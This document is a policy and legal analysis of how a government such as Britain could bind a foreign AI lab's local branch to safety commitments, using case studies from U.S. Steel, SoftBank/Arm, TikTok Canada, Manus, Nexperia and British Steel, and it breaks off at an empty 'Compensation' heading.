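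Canada and U.S. Steel settled on 12 December 2011, before any court had decided whether the company had broken its promises. U.S. Steel agreed to keep producing steel in Canada, operate both of its Canadian plants until 2015, invest another C$50 million, and give C$3 million to community and educational programmes. The industry minister said Canada would probably not have won these benefits in court (Government of Canada, 2011). He may have been right, but the announced terms included no figures for jobs or production, the issues the government had sued over. In 2013 U.S. Steel announced that it would permanently stop making steel at Hamilton but continue some other work there.

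The case establishes that a government can sue a foreign parent on a promise the parent itself made. But the process is slow, and a lab may release several generations of models in the time it took to settle with U.S. Steel. A British government relying on a similar undertaking would therefore need a way to get a court order within days.

### SoftBank and Arm

Britain added a system of binding promises to its takeover rules because two American companies had embarrassed the government. During its 2010 bid for the chocolate maker Cadbury, Kraft suggested that it could keep the Somerdale factory open, then announced soon after winning that it could not. The Takeover Panel, which regulates bids for British public companies, publicly criticised Kraft for having no reasonable basis for its belief. Pfizer offered the prime minister five-year commitments on research and jobs during its failed 2014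 bid for the drug company AstraZeneca. It called them legally binding, but its chief executive then admitted to members of Parliament that job cuts would follow, according to Fortune (2016).

The Takeover Panel's *Post-Offer Undertakings and Intention Statements* (2014) sets out rules that took effect in January 2015. A bidder can now choose between an intention statement, which must be accurate and reasonable when made, and a post-offer undertaking, which it must carry out. Before giving an undertaking, the bidder must consult the Panel. It must also label the promise as an undertaking and state any exceptions. Afterwards it sends the Panel written reports, and the Panel can require an independent supervisor. If persuasion fails, the Panel can go to the High Court, and anyone who defies the court's order risks a fine or prison for contempt. The Panel expects to be most effective when it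 acts before a breach, since a court may struggle to reverse a factory closure.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, was the first bidder to give unconditional undertakings under these rules when it bought the Cambridge chip designer Arm for £24.4 billion in 2016. The main terms, listed in City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won "national interest" backing from Theresa May*, were that SoftBank would double Arm's British workforce to at least 3,498 within five years, maintain the share of technical staff, employ more people abroad, and keep the global headquarters in Cambridge for at least five years. *First scheme of arrangement including post-offer undertakings sanctioned by the court* (Thornton, 2016) reports that SoftBank also promised to make Arm give matching undertakings within 45 days of the takeover, so both the owner and the local company would be bound.

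The headcount promise worked. In the autumn of 2020, with a year to go, Arm had 3,004 British employees and was 490 short of its target, as TechRadar's *Arm scrambling to meet pledge to double UK headcount* reported. Its British workforce then grew almost twice as fast as in the year before and passed 3,500 in 2021. In 2022 Arm cut about 700 British jobs, roughly 40% of those it had added under the pledge (UKTN's *Arm cuts 40% of UK jobs created by SoftBank’s 2016 pledge* (2022)). This broke no promise, because the pledge's five years had ended. The cuts left about 2,800 employees in Britain, according to City A.M.'s *Chip designer Arm’s workforce nearly halves despite SoftBank promise*, still about 1,000 more than before the takeover.

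The headquarters promise was weaker than it sounded. According to Thornton, the High Court judge who approved the takeover noted that SoftBank only had to maintain a presence in Cambridge that it "designated" as the headquarters, and did not have to hold board meetings there. A lab could likewise promise to base its safety work in London and keep the promise with a nominal office there, while executives in California made every decision. Even so, Arm (2026) still gave a Cambridge address as its principal executive office in July 2026, almost five years after the undertaking ran out, which suggests that SoftBank had its own reasons to keep it there.

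These rules would be of little use against the example branch, because its parent already owns all of it. They apply only to promises that a bidder publishes during a bid for a public company. When a promise is made directly to a government instead, the government has to enforce it by some other means. *Committed to the Deal*, by Herbert Smith Freehills, the law firm that advised the Panel on the Arm case, predicted that post-offer undertakings would remain rare.

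### TikTok Canada

The dispute over TikTok's Canadian company is the closest parallel to a foreign AI lab's branch, because the local office did not run the technology that worried the government. TikTok's owners set up TikTok Technology Canada in British Columbia in 2020 to handle marketing and advertising and to work with the app's video creators. TikTok Ltd. owned the company directly, and the Chinese company ByteDance owned TikTok Ltd. through other companies, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing for the industry minister.

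On 6 November 2024 the Government of Canada (2024) announced that it had ordered TikTok to wind up its Canadian business after a national security review. It could do so because Canadian law treats founding a business as an investment. The order applied only to the company, so Canadians could still use TikTok and post videos, which the minister called "a personal choice". TikTok would have to close its offices in Toronto and Vancouver, which it said would eliminate hundreds of jobs, while the app kept collecting data from millions of Canadian users.

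Critics questioned Canada's decision to close TikTok's Canadian operations but leave the app available. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada’s TikTok operations ban overturned by Federal Court* that this had never addressed the main worries about privacy and security. The federal privacy commissioner told members of Parliament that the closure would make it harder to obtain documents and interviews from the company when investigating it.

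TikTok Canada went to court a month after the order, arguing that the government had not been open about its reasons and had not clearly connected the closure to the alleged threats. No judge ruled on those arguments. On 21 January 2026 the Federal Court set the order aside and sent the case back to the minister at both sides' request, without giving substantive reasons, according to Cassels' *More Time on the Clock for TikTok* (2026). Geist said the government had "caved", but it may have just preferred a deal to a closure. Either way, Canadian courts still have not ruled on whether a government may shut a foreign company's office on security grounds and leave its product available.

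The new review took less than seven weeks. On 9 March 2026 the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, allowed the business to continue on the strength of legally binding undertakings, which she outlined in the Government of Canada's *Minister Joly’s statement on the outcome of the further national security review* (2026):

- TikTok will add security gateways and privacy technology to control who can reach Canadian users' data.
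- It will strengthen protections for minors, in line with an investigation by the privacy commissioner.
- An independent monitor will audit the controls on data access and check them continuously.
- TikTok Canada will keep a physical presence in the country and invest in Canadian culture.

On paper, Canada did better by keeping the office open than it would have by closing it. The closure order would not have changed how TikTok handles data, whereas the undertakings address this directly and keep people in Canada whom investigators can question. But the public has only an outline of the undertakings. Cassels' *TikTok Reaches Deal with Federal Government to Continue Operating in Canada* (2026) observes that Joly did not identify the technology or say how much the cultural spending would be.

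The larger doubt is whether Canada can enforce TikTok's promises. *Canada is copying Europe's TikTok curbs, but without the teeth* (Osman, 2026) reports that a government spokesperson, citing confidentiality, would not explain what would happen if TikTok broke them. Canada's privacy commissioner has no power to fine companies. Ireland's data protection regulator does, and in 2025 it fined TikTok the equivalent of C$829 million after finding that staff in China had remotely accessed European users' data. Osman's title is a little unfair, since the Investment Canada Act does provide for court orders and daily penalties. But at C$25,000 a day, the penalties would take about 90 years to equal the Irish fine. Teresa Scassa, another Ottawa law professor, told Osman that the government might have to consider closing the business again, which would bring back the problems of the 2024 order.

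Joly attributed the promises to TikTok Canada, but that is a marketing company and is unlikely to control the systems that store users' data, so other TikTok companies will have to do most of the work of keeping them. If they refused, a court could punish TikTok Canada for failing to do something it had no means of doing. The monitor might at least discover the refusal quickly.

### The memorandum with Google DeepMind

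Britain's agreement with Google DeepMind has the opposite weakness. The UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, published on 11 December 2025, is "voluntary, not legally binding", so Google has no legal duty to carry it out. It is between the technology secretary, acting for the Crown, and Google LLC of Mountain View, California. Liz Kendall signed for the government and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed for the company. Google LLC is a far more useful party than DeepMind Technologies, the British subsidiary, because it belongs to the American side of the group, which now makes the decisions about the models.

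Most of the memorandum concerns public services and science. On security, Google DeepMind is to give the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, "priority technical access to its frontier models". They will also do joint research and exchange more technical information, including signs that AI progress is speeding up and evidence of new security risks. The memorandum does not define "priority", set a deadline for access, or mention internal deployment, meaning a lab's use of a model in-house before or without releasing it. Google could give AISI a model the day before release, or withhold one that only its own staff use, without clearly departing from the text.

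An informal arrangement is defensible because engineers may share more with AISI when lawyers have not negotiated every sentence, and because both sides can adjust the work as models change. Google also benefits from expert testing and from good relations with a government that buys technology. However, the memorandum rules out any advantage or disadvantage for Google in competing for public contracts, so the government cannot use those contracts to reward cooperation. Goodwill is also least dependable when AISI most needs it, such as when a test might delay an important product.

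The memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, so it should end around December 2028. Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind eight months after the memorandum was published. The arrangement continues because the party is Google LLC, but the British government now relies on the goodwill of executives who did not sign it. A binding undertaking would have the same legal force under any management.

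### What the example branch could promise

A serious safety undertaking would need a signature from the company that controls the models and a court that can enforce the undertaking, which these two agreements lack. The British government cannot offer approval in exchange, because the example branch already exists and nobody is buying it. The government could wait until a large investor buys into the parent and then ask for promises during the screening review. Or it could offer something else the parent wants, such as access to public data or help with a new data centre, and put the promises in a contract. The parent could also sign a deed poll, a formal document in which one party makes a promise that those it names can enforce, even if they gave nothing in return.

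The outline below divides each undertaking between the two companies. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Undertaking | What the subsidiary could perform alone | What needs the parent's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Safety officer | Employ a security-vetted officer in London who can stop local work | Agree not to overrule the officer without telling AISI |
| Staff concerns | Let its researchers take safety concerns to AISI without punishment | Protect their company shares and computer accounts as well |
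| Test records | Keep copies in London of the safety tests its staff run | Allow AISI to see them, and add tests run elsewhere |
| Incidents | Report serious incidents its staff know about within 72 hours | Report incidents in the parent's own systems |
| Model access | Make researchers available to explain a model | Give AISI access 30 days before release or internal deployment |
| Security of the weights | Secure laptops and accounts in London | Protect the weights themselves and pay for an outside audit |
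| Pausing dangerous work | Stop its 300 researchers from working on a model | Stop the training run |
| Safety research | Keep at least 60 safety researchers on its staff | Guarantee them money, compute and access to models |

The subsidiary's own promises are worth having because they would give AISI informed people to talk to and early warning of anything those people knew. But even these promises depend on the parent not interfering, because a sole shareholder can replace the subsidiary's directors, and the test records may legally belong to the parent. The parent should therefore commit to making the subsidiary keep its promises, as SoftBank did for Arm. Promises about model access, protection of the weights and a halt to training need the parent's signature from the start. These are also the most like the testing that some people want Parliament to make compulsory.

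English courts normally base damages for a broken contract on the loss caused, and the government would struggle to put a price on a safety test that never took place. The contract could fix a sum in advance, which a court would enforce unless it was out of all proportion to the government's legitimate interest in performance. The parent could also accept the authority of the English courts, name someone in London to receive legal papers, and leave a deposit with a British bank. The government could then sue for a missed payment and collect the money in Britain.

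The job cuts at Arm after 2021 suggest that a fixed term of three or five years would be a poor fit. The promises could instead last as long as anyone in London worked on a frontier model, with the technical details open to revision each year. The parent could escape the promises by moving the work to California, so it should also have to give six months' notice before closing the office or transferring a safety team. AISI could use that time to interview the researchers and copy the test records while both were still in London.

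## Controls on technology leaving the host country

A parent company can take work out of Britain without closing its London office by having the researchers send their code and results to California, as they already do every day. Export controls are the main legal tool a government has over such transfers. They require a licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad, which the government can refuse or attach conditions to. They apply whether or not the company changes ownership, so in principle an exporter has to apply again whenever it has something new to send.

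British controls come mainly from the Export Control Order 2008, which ministers made under the Export Control Act 2002, and from an EU regulation that Britain kept after Brexit. The EU has since replaced that regulation with Regulation 2021/821, which also applies in Northern Ireland. Both systems rely on lists of military items and of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The dual-use lists remain very similar because Britain and the EU take most of their entries from the same international agreements.

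### How the rules treat knowledge

Under both systems, a company exports technology when it emails a controlled file to someone abroad or uploads it to a foreign server. The EU regulation also counts making a file available online to people outside the Union, even if the file stays on a server in Munich. The British Order also covers a telephone call if the caller reads out a controlled document or describes it closely enough to have much the same effect. The EU regulation covers technology described over any voice connection, so a detailed explanation on a video call could need a licence.

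Neither law exempts transfers inside a corporate group. A London subsidiary that sends a listed design to its American parent is an exporter, just as if the recipient were an unrelated company. The EU does have a general authorisation for software and technology that companies share with their sister companies and subsidiaries in countries such as India, Singapore and South Korea. It leaves out the United States because a broader authorisation already covers most dual-use exports to the United States and a few other allies. Britain has kept an equivalent of that broader authorisation. A company that uses one of these authorisations must register and keep records, but officials do not examine each transfer beforehand.

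Both systems control technical assistance, such as training or advice, less strictly than files. The British Order restricts it mainly when it could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The EU regulation also covers help with listed items for military use in countries under an arms embargo, but exempts help given to people in the United States. An engineer in London who advises colleagues in California will therefore rarely need a licence for the advice itself. Britain also does not normally require a licence when a foreign researcher learns something inside the London office, though American rules can treat a similar disclosure as an export.

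### Research and published information

The lists do not control basic scientific research or technology that is already in the public domain. They define basic scientific research as work done principally to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a practical aim. Under the Export Control Act, ministers also may not use an order to restrict the ordinary communication of scientific research, or the publication of information, unless the restriction is necessary and goes no further than it must.

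A Dutch dispute about bird flu shows how narrowly a government can read these exemptions. In 2012 the virologist Ron Fouchier wanted to publish experiments that had made the H5N1 virus transmissible through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government required him to get an export licence before sending the manuscript to the American journal *Science*. He applied for and received one under protest, and his employer, the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, challenged the requirement in court. In 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government, holding that the experiments went beyond basic research because they had a practical aim, and that the public-domain exemption did not cover methods the paper would disclose for the first time. An appeal court set the ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, so the point remains open.

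Under the Haarlem court's reasoning, most work at a frontier lab would fail the test for basic research because the lab does it to build a better product, though a London team studying why neural networks learn at all might pass. The public-domain exemption is more useful to a lab. Once a company has lawfully published a method, anyone may send it anywhere, so a control on private transfers could encourage a lab to publish something it would otherwise have kept secret.

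### Whether AI is on the lists

Neither the British nor the EU export control list has an entry for general-purpose AI models, their weights or the methods for training them, even after Britain added national controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology in April 2024 and the EU made similar additions in November 2025. EU member states can add items to national lists for reasons of public security or human rights, so Germany could control a training method without waiting for the EU to act.

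Some AI work may fall under entries written for other purposes. Both lists cover technology for developing intrusion software, which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or change how programs run, with exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. They also cover the know-how needed to produce certain dangerous pathogens. A London safety team that tests whether a model can help with either task may keep reference answers detailed enough to need an export licence, so the test materials are more likely to be controlled than the model itself.

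Catch-all rules extend the controls to unlisted items. One applies to anything that may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them. It covers every destination, including allies, and applies if the government has warned the exporter or the exporter knows of the intended use, though in Britain reasonable suspicion is enough. Another applies to certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo. In 2022 Britain widened its version to cover items meant for those countries' armed forces, police or intelligence services, and extended it to China. The EU regulation has a further catch-all rule for surveillance tools that may be used for repression.

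These rules add very little for a lab with an American parent. The military rule would not apply even if the parent sold its models to the Pentagon, because the United States is not under an embargo. The weapons rule depends on what the exporter knows or suspects about the intended use. A parent that wants a better chatbot does not intend to make a biological weapon, even if a criminal might later try to use the chatbot to make one. However, the government could immediately require a licence if the same London researcher sent the same code to a military laboratory in China.

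### Manus

China's reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus is the most important test so far of a state's power over AI technology that has left its territory. Manus makes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as research or coding with little supervision. Its founder, Xiao Hong, set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022, and a Singapore company with nearly the same name followed in about 2023, according to a Chinese disputes lawyer writing for the legal publisher Chambers. Lv reports in *China Orders Meta to Unwind USD2 Billion Takeover of AI Startup Manus* that the team started work on the agent in October 2024 and developed it in Beijing and Wuhan.

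The product came out in March 2025, and a month later the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment. In June the company said it would move its headquarters to Singapore. According to Lv, in July it moved about 40 of its 120 key technical staff there, laid off the rest, and blocked Chinese internet addresses from its website. Access to American investment was one reason for companies like Manus to leave. US rules had restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies since January 2025, and Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) explains that investors responded by pressing start-ups with Chinese origins to move their staff abroad and stop serving the Chinese market.

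Manus, formally a Singaporean company, announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta, the American owner of Facebook. Press estimates of the purchase price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion, and neither company published a figure. Meta said that Manus would shut down its operations in China, according to Fortune (2026).

On 8 January 2026, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry said that the ministry and other departments would assess whether the Meta-Manus deal complied with the laws on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*. The newsletter said that China might not punish Manus, since the company seemed to have left the country completely.

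In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, called Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, who were both based in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules by the company's Chinese entities, then told them they could travel within China but not leave it, according to a Financial Times report quoted by OODA Loop. Accounts differ on how formal the restriction was. Chambers points out that the Wall Street Journal described it as guidance. The Commerce Ministry said in April that it was not aware of the matter.

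On 27 April the commission's office for foreign investment security review prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to reverse it. The deal had closed four months earlier, and Meta had already integrated Manus's operations. The companies had a preliminary deadline of several weeks to reverse the deal and restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*.

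Separating the companies took until the end of the summer. In June Meta cut Manus off from its data systems while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some user data created since the day of the sale. People close to the company said that earlier shareholders, including the Chinese technology group Tencent, had paid Meta $2 billion for it, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). By September the founders were running Manus again.

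Manus's parent company raised more than $500 million in October from investors including Tencent. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) repeats a June report that Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong share listing. A person familiar with the matter said the listing process would not begin before 2027.

China got the ownership it wanted, but it is less clear whether it got the technology back. Manus had not announced that its engineers would return to Beijing. Meta's staff had worked alongside them for months, and deleting user data does not remove what people know about how the agent works.

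### The law behind the order

The order rested on foreign investment law. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) attributes it to the office that administers China's 2021 rules on security reviews of foreign investment. Those rules cover investments in key technologies and important information technology that give a foreign investor actual control. They also let the government order the parties to a completed deal to restore the situation that existed before it. According to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), the order was China's first use of the rules to reverse a completed deal.

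The difficulty was that Meta had bought a company in Singapore. The order gave no reasons, so any account of how the government dealt with this is a reconstruction. Chambers starts from China's Foreign Investment Law, which covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly". The order referred to the Manus "project" instead of naming a company, so officials may have treated the Beijing research, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous matter, in which an American buyer indirectly took control of something that had begun in China. The argument is plausible, but neither the rules nor the order indicates how much of a company's history must be Chinese, or when that history stops mattering.

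Many lawyers had expected a case about export controls. The trade law scholar Cui Fan had called for an investigation on those grounds, and the Financial Times reported in January that officials were considering whether the move to Singapore had needed an export licence. On this theory, Manus would have broken the law in the summer of 2025, months before the sale to Meta. Liu Anbang, a lawyer quoted by Lv, said that transferring staff, sharing code or moving a business might count as exporting technology without a licence. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) suggested that the controls might extend to source code and training methods.

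The theory depends on China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. China first published the catalogue in 2001 and revised it most recently in July 2025. It fits an AI agent poorly. In the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the entry on information processing has 18 parts, and most concern Chinese-language tasks such as recognising handwritten characters. One part covers AI interfaces, but only specialised ones for Chinese and minority languages. Another covers systems that learn users' preferences to send them personalised information, and Morgan Lewis says China added it in 2020 with recommendation algorithms in mind. A lawyer could argue that Manus also learns what its users want, but the same argument would apply to almost any modern software.

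The catalogue has no specific entry for large language models, generative AI or AI agents. Even if it had one, the government could have punished an illegal transfer, but export-control law would not have allowed it to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, as both law firms point out. The Commerce Ministry said it would assess export control but never announced a finding. The case is therefore poor evidence that sending AI methods out of China requires a licence.

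China has since tied its investment controls more closely to its export controls. New State Council rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. According to Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, they cover technology transferred as part of an investment, including through licensing, technical services or know-how contributed in return for shares. They also create a security review for outbound investments that involve sensitive technology, and the government can order an investor who violates the review rules to stop the investment or sell it. These rules might have let officials examine Manus's move to Singapore while it was happening.

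### What gave China power over a company in Singapore

China needed Manus and Meta to cooperate because it could not send officers into Manus's Singapore office or Meta's headquarters. Morgan Lewis argues that a government's chances of getting cooperation in such cases depend on how many ties the parties still have to the country, and Manus and Meta had several. The two founders went to Beijing for the March meeting and could not easily leave. They may also have had family and property in China. Officials were still asking about the company's Chinese entities in March, which suggests that Manus had not closed them all, although Morgan Lewis describes the original company as dissolved.

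Meta had its own reasons to comply. Its apps are blocked in China, but its annual report for 2024 shows about $18 billion of revenue from customers there, mostly companies that advertise to people abroad. It also needs Chinese suppliers for some of its hardware. If the reported price is right, Meta lost little money by complying, because investors with close ties to China were willing to buy the company for roughly what Meta had paid. A government without such investors might have left Meta unable to keep the company or sell it, which would have given Meta far more reason to resist.

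No public evidence shows which of these pressures mattered most. The travel restriction was the most forceful, and it worked only because the founders had come to China. If they had stayed in Singapore, the Chinese government would have had to rely on Meta's business interests and whatever remained of Manus in China.

Britain could not copy most of this lawfully. No British minister has a general power to keep a company's executives in the country during a regulatory review. Police could arrest someone suspected of knowingly evading export controls, an offence that carries up to ten years in prison, and a court could require the suspect to surrender their passport as a condition of bail. A civil court can also hold a passport for a short time to support certain orders. A judge would examine the grounds in each case, and a training method that is not on the export control list would not provide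 any.

A British order would also have to differ from a Chinese one. China's Foreign Investment Law makes a security review decision final, with no appeal to a court or an administrative body. Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act, a final order must give reasons, and the parties can seek judicial review. Ministers can leave sensitive reasons out of the published version. They would find it hard to argue that foreigners buying too many promising British companies is a national security risk.

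Britain could lawfully reach a similar result. Suppose a start-up developed an AI agent in London, moved all its staff to Singapore and then sold itself to a foreign buyer. If it still had British customers, ministers could review the sale under the Act, and perhaps reverse it, without relying on any claim about where its technology came from. Enforcing their order would depend, just as much as enforcing the Chinese one, on what the buyer and the founders stood to lose in the country that issued it.

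### Sending a training method from London to California

Suppose a researcher at the example branch finds a way to train a model with half the usual compute and uploads the code to the parent's servers. The upload is an export, but the researcher would not need a licence today because no entry on the control list covers the method and the parent does not intend a forbidden use. Other transfers from the same office could require a licence.

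| What the branch sends or uses | Licence needed today? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code for a general training method | No | No list entry covers it |
| A published paper about the method | No | The method is unlisted, and public information is exempt |
| Advice from a researcher who has moved to California | Normally no | Britain restricts such advice mainly when it concerns weapons of mass destruction |
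| Technology for building intrusion software | Probably | It is listed, though a general licence may already cover the United States |
| Test answers explaining how to produce a listed pathogen | Possibly | It depends on the detail and on how much is already public |
| Weights on American servers | No | The weights never leave Britain |

Ministers could add AI technology to the Export Control Order without a new act of Parliament. They could list, for example, technology for training models above a certain level of capability or compute. The Export Control Act allows controls on technology whose export could harm national security or contribute to weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or serious crime. A method for making much more capable models might meet that test if officials had evidence that such models gave real help to attackers. Ministers would also have to show that the new entry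 restricted scientific communication no more than necessary, which would be difficult if it covered every improvement in machine learning.

Approving each transfer separately would be unworkable, since 300 researchers may upload code thousands of times a week. The government would have to issue an open licence covering repeated transfers to a named recipient for a fixed period, perhaps a year. The branch would then have to apply for renewal, and the government could revise the terms. The main attraction of export licensing for a safety regulator is that ministers could intervene at every renewal for as long as the London branch produces work that the parent wants, rather than once per deal, as under investment screening.

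The government can attach conditions to a licence, and some safety conditions would fit the purpose of the Act. It could require the parent to store the method on well-protected systems and not pass it on, and require the branch to tell AISI what the method does and keep a copy in London. These conditions address the danger that the technology reaches someone who would misuse it, and export licences already contain similar terms.

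It would be easier to challenge a condition that AISI must test any model trained with the method before the parent uses it. Such a condition would regulate what an American company does with its own model on its own computers, and the Act does not give ministers a general power to supervise AI. The argument for the condition is that a training method does no harm until someone trains a model with it, so testing that model is the most direct check on whether the export was dangerous. A court might accept a requirement to test whether the model helps with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, because the Act covers those dangers. It would probably not accept a requirement to test for biased answers or bad medical advice.

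Even a lawful condition would restrain the parent only to the extent that it needed further transfers. The subsidiary would hold the licence, so a breach by the parent would not automatically make the subsidiary guilty of an offence. The government could ask the parent to sign an undertaking on how it would use the technology, and could suspend the licence if the parent broke that undertaking, but the parent would keep whatever it had already received. It could also move the work to California, since people who emigrate do not normally need an export licence for the methods they know.

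Violations would also be hard to detect, because customs officers cannot inspect data sent over an encrypted connection between London and California the way they can inspect a physical shipment. Inspectors would have to rely on the branch's own records and on employees who reported violations.

Officials would also have to decide on the licence before anyone knew whether the method was dangerous. Researchers usually find out how capable a method makes a model by training one with it, and the example branch does this on American computers after the code has left London.

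## Emergency control and nationalisation of foreign-owned companies

A government that cannot get what it wants through licences or promises can try to take control of the company. Ministers can give orders about management decisions while the owner keeps its shares, a court can replace the directors, or the state can buy the business whether or not the owner wants to sell. These powers go further than Canada's order to wind up TikTok's local company, which would have closed the business without giving anyone else control. Two European countries have recently used such powers on Chinese-owned manufacturers.

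### Nexperia

Nexperia, the Chinese-owned company that Britain ordered to sell the Newport factory, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It has its head office in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and is owned by Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued Nexperia an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that allows ministers to secure supplies in preparation for an emergency. No minister had used it before. The order allowed Karremans, for one year, to block or reverse any decision that threatened Nexperia's future as a Dutch and European company or Europe's supply of its chips. Ordinary production could continue, and Wingtech still owned the shares.

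Removing Nexperia's chief executive required a court order. Some of the company's other executives went to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes about the management of companies. If the chamber finds good reason to doubt a company's conduct, it can order an investigation and impose temporary measures. On 1 October it suspended Zhang Xuezheng, who was Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's controlling shareholder. After a hearing a few days later, it kept the suspension in place, appointed an outside director with a deciding vote, and put a custodian in charge of all but one of Nexperia's shares. The judges had seen evidence that Zhang had made Nexperia order far more silicon wafers than it needed from another company he controlled.

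French courts have a similar power, and in 1965 one used it to put an administrator in charge of the American-controlled company Fruehauf-France. English law has no close equivalent. English courts mostly intervene in a company's management to protect its shareholders, and an AI lab's subsidiary usually has only one shareholder, its parent company. A minister can ask a court to wind up a company in the public interest, and the court can quickly appoint a provisional liquidator to take charge, but that process normally ends with the company's dissolution.

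China responded on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting finished parts. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent many to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging and testing. The plant had handled about 70% of Nexperia's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. In late October Nexperia stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, where local managers had told staff they could disregard instructions from the Netherlands.

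China began to allow exports again in November, and on 19 November Karremans suspended the order as a gesture of goodwill. But he could not suspend the court's measures, and Zhang did not return to his post. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation of the company.

By late 2026 Nexperia had in effect become two businesses. The Chinese one had found other sources of wafers and restarted the Dongguan plant. The Dutch head office could not get financial information from its Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026). Each side was also suing the other in its own country. A court in Dongguan had frozen about $300 million of assets belonging to Nexperia and others, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle*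 (2026). Wingtech was claiming 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) in damages, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). Nexperia was seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for setting up a rival supply chain, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber allowed its appointees to look for investors who might buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. The court also ordered Wingtech not to interfere and to withdraw two claims from its lawsuit in Dongguan. Wingtech says most of these obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. The appointees deny that they want to expropriate Wingtech, but Wingtech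 says they had proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and accept a minority stake in the rest. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

Nexperia's Dutch company headed the group and legally owned its Chinese plants, yet the Dutch authorities lost control of those plants within weeks. Britain would be in a weaker position with an American AI lab. The lab's London subsidiary is near the bottom of its group and usually owns nothing abroad, so a court that replaced the subsidiary's directors would gain no legal claim to the lab's data centres abroad.

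### British Steel

Britain's most recent state takeover was of British Steel. Jingye, a Chinese steelmaker, had bought the company in March 2020 for about £53 million, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (2026). In the spring of 2025, Jingye moved towards closing the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last still working in the country. Blast furnaces are very hard to restart once they go cold, so the government recalled Parliament on Saturday 12 April and passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* the same day.

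If a steelmaker is likely to stop using assets in England, the Act allows the minister to direct it to keep them in use. The directions can require the company to sign contracts, appoint officers, make payments or hand over information. If the company disobeys, or the minister thinks it might, the minister can do anything with the assets that the company could have done. Officials can enter the site by force and require anyone there to help. The government can recover its costs from the company or from others in the same group, and a parent that deliberately obstructs a direction commits an offence. Individuals face up to two years in prison. Unlike a screening order, a direction does not require a sale or takeover (American Legal Blogger, 2025).

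Parliament could give ministers similar powers over AI labs. A direction might require a London subsidiary to preserve its test records, appoint a safety officer or stop its staff working on a particular model. But the steel directions worked because everything the minister wanted to keep running was at Scunthorpe. A direction to maintain a model's safety monitoring would fail if the monitoring ran on servers in the United States and the parent switched it off.

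By 14 May 2026, controlling British Steel had cost the government about £484 million in raw materials, wages and other running costs, according to a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2026). Talks with Jingye about a sale had failed. *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) therefore announced a nationalisation bill that would let ministers transfer either a steelmaker's shares or its property to public ownership if this was in the public interest. The bill listed national security, critical infrastructure and the economy as possible reasons, but left ministers free to rely on others. In the Commons debate recorded by Hansard (2026), the Conservative MP Jeremy Wright objected that it covered companies with as little as 1% of their business in iron or steel.

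The steel nationalisation bill became law on 15 July 2026. Ministers signed the UK Parliament's *British Steel Limited Property Transfer Regulations 2026* (2026) that day, and British Steel passed into public ownership on 16 July. According to Hansard's *British Steel* (2026), a minister apologised to MPs for not showing them the regulations first and said commercial and diplomatic sensitivities had made it necessary to act outside working hours. Under a late amendment, ministers can extend the transfer powers only two years at a time, according to Westminster Brief. The Act covers only steel, so the government would need another Act to nationalise an AI lab.

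### Compensation

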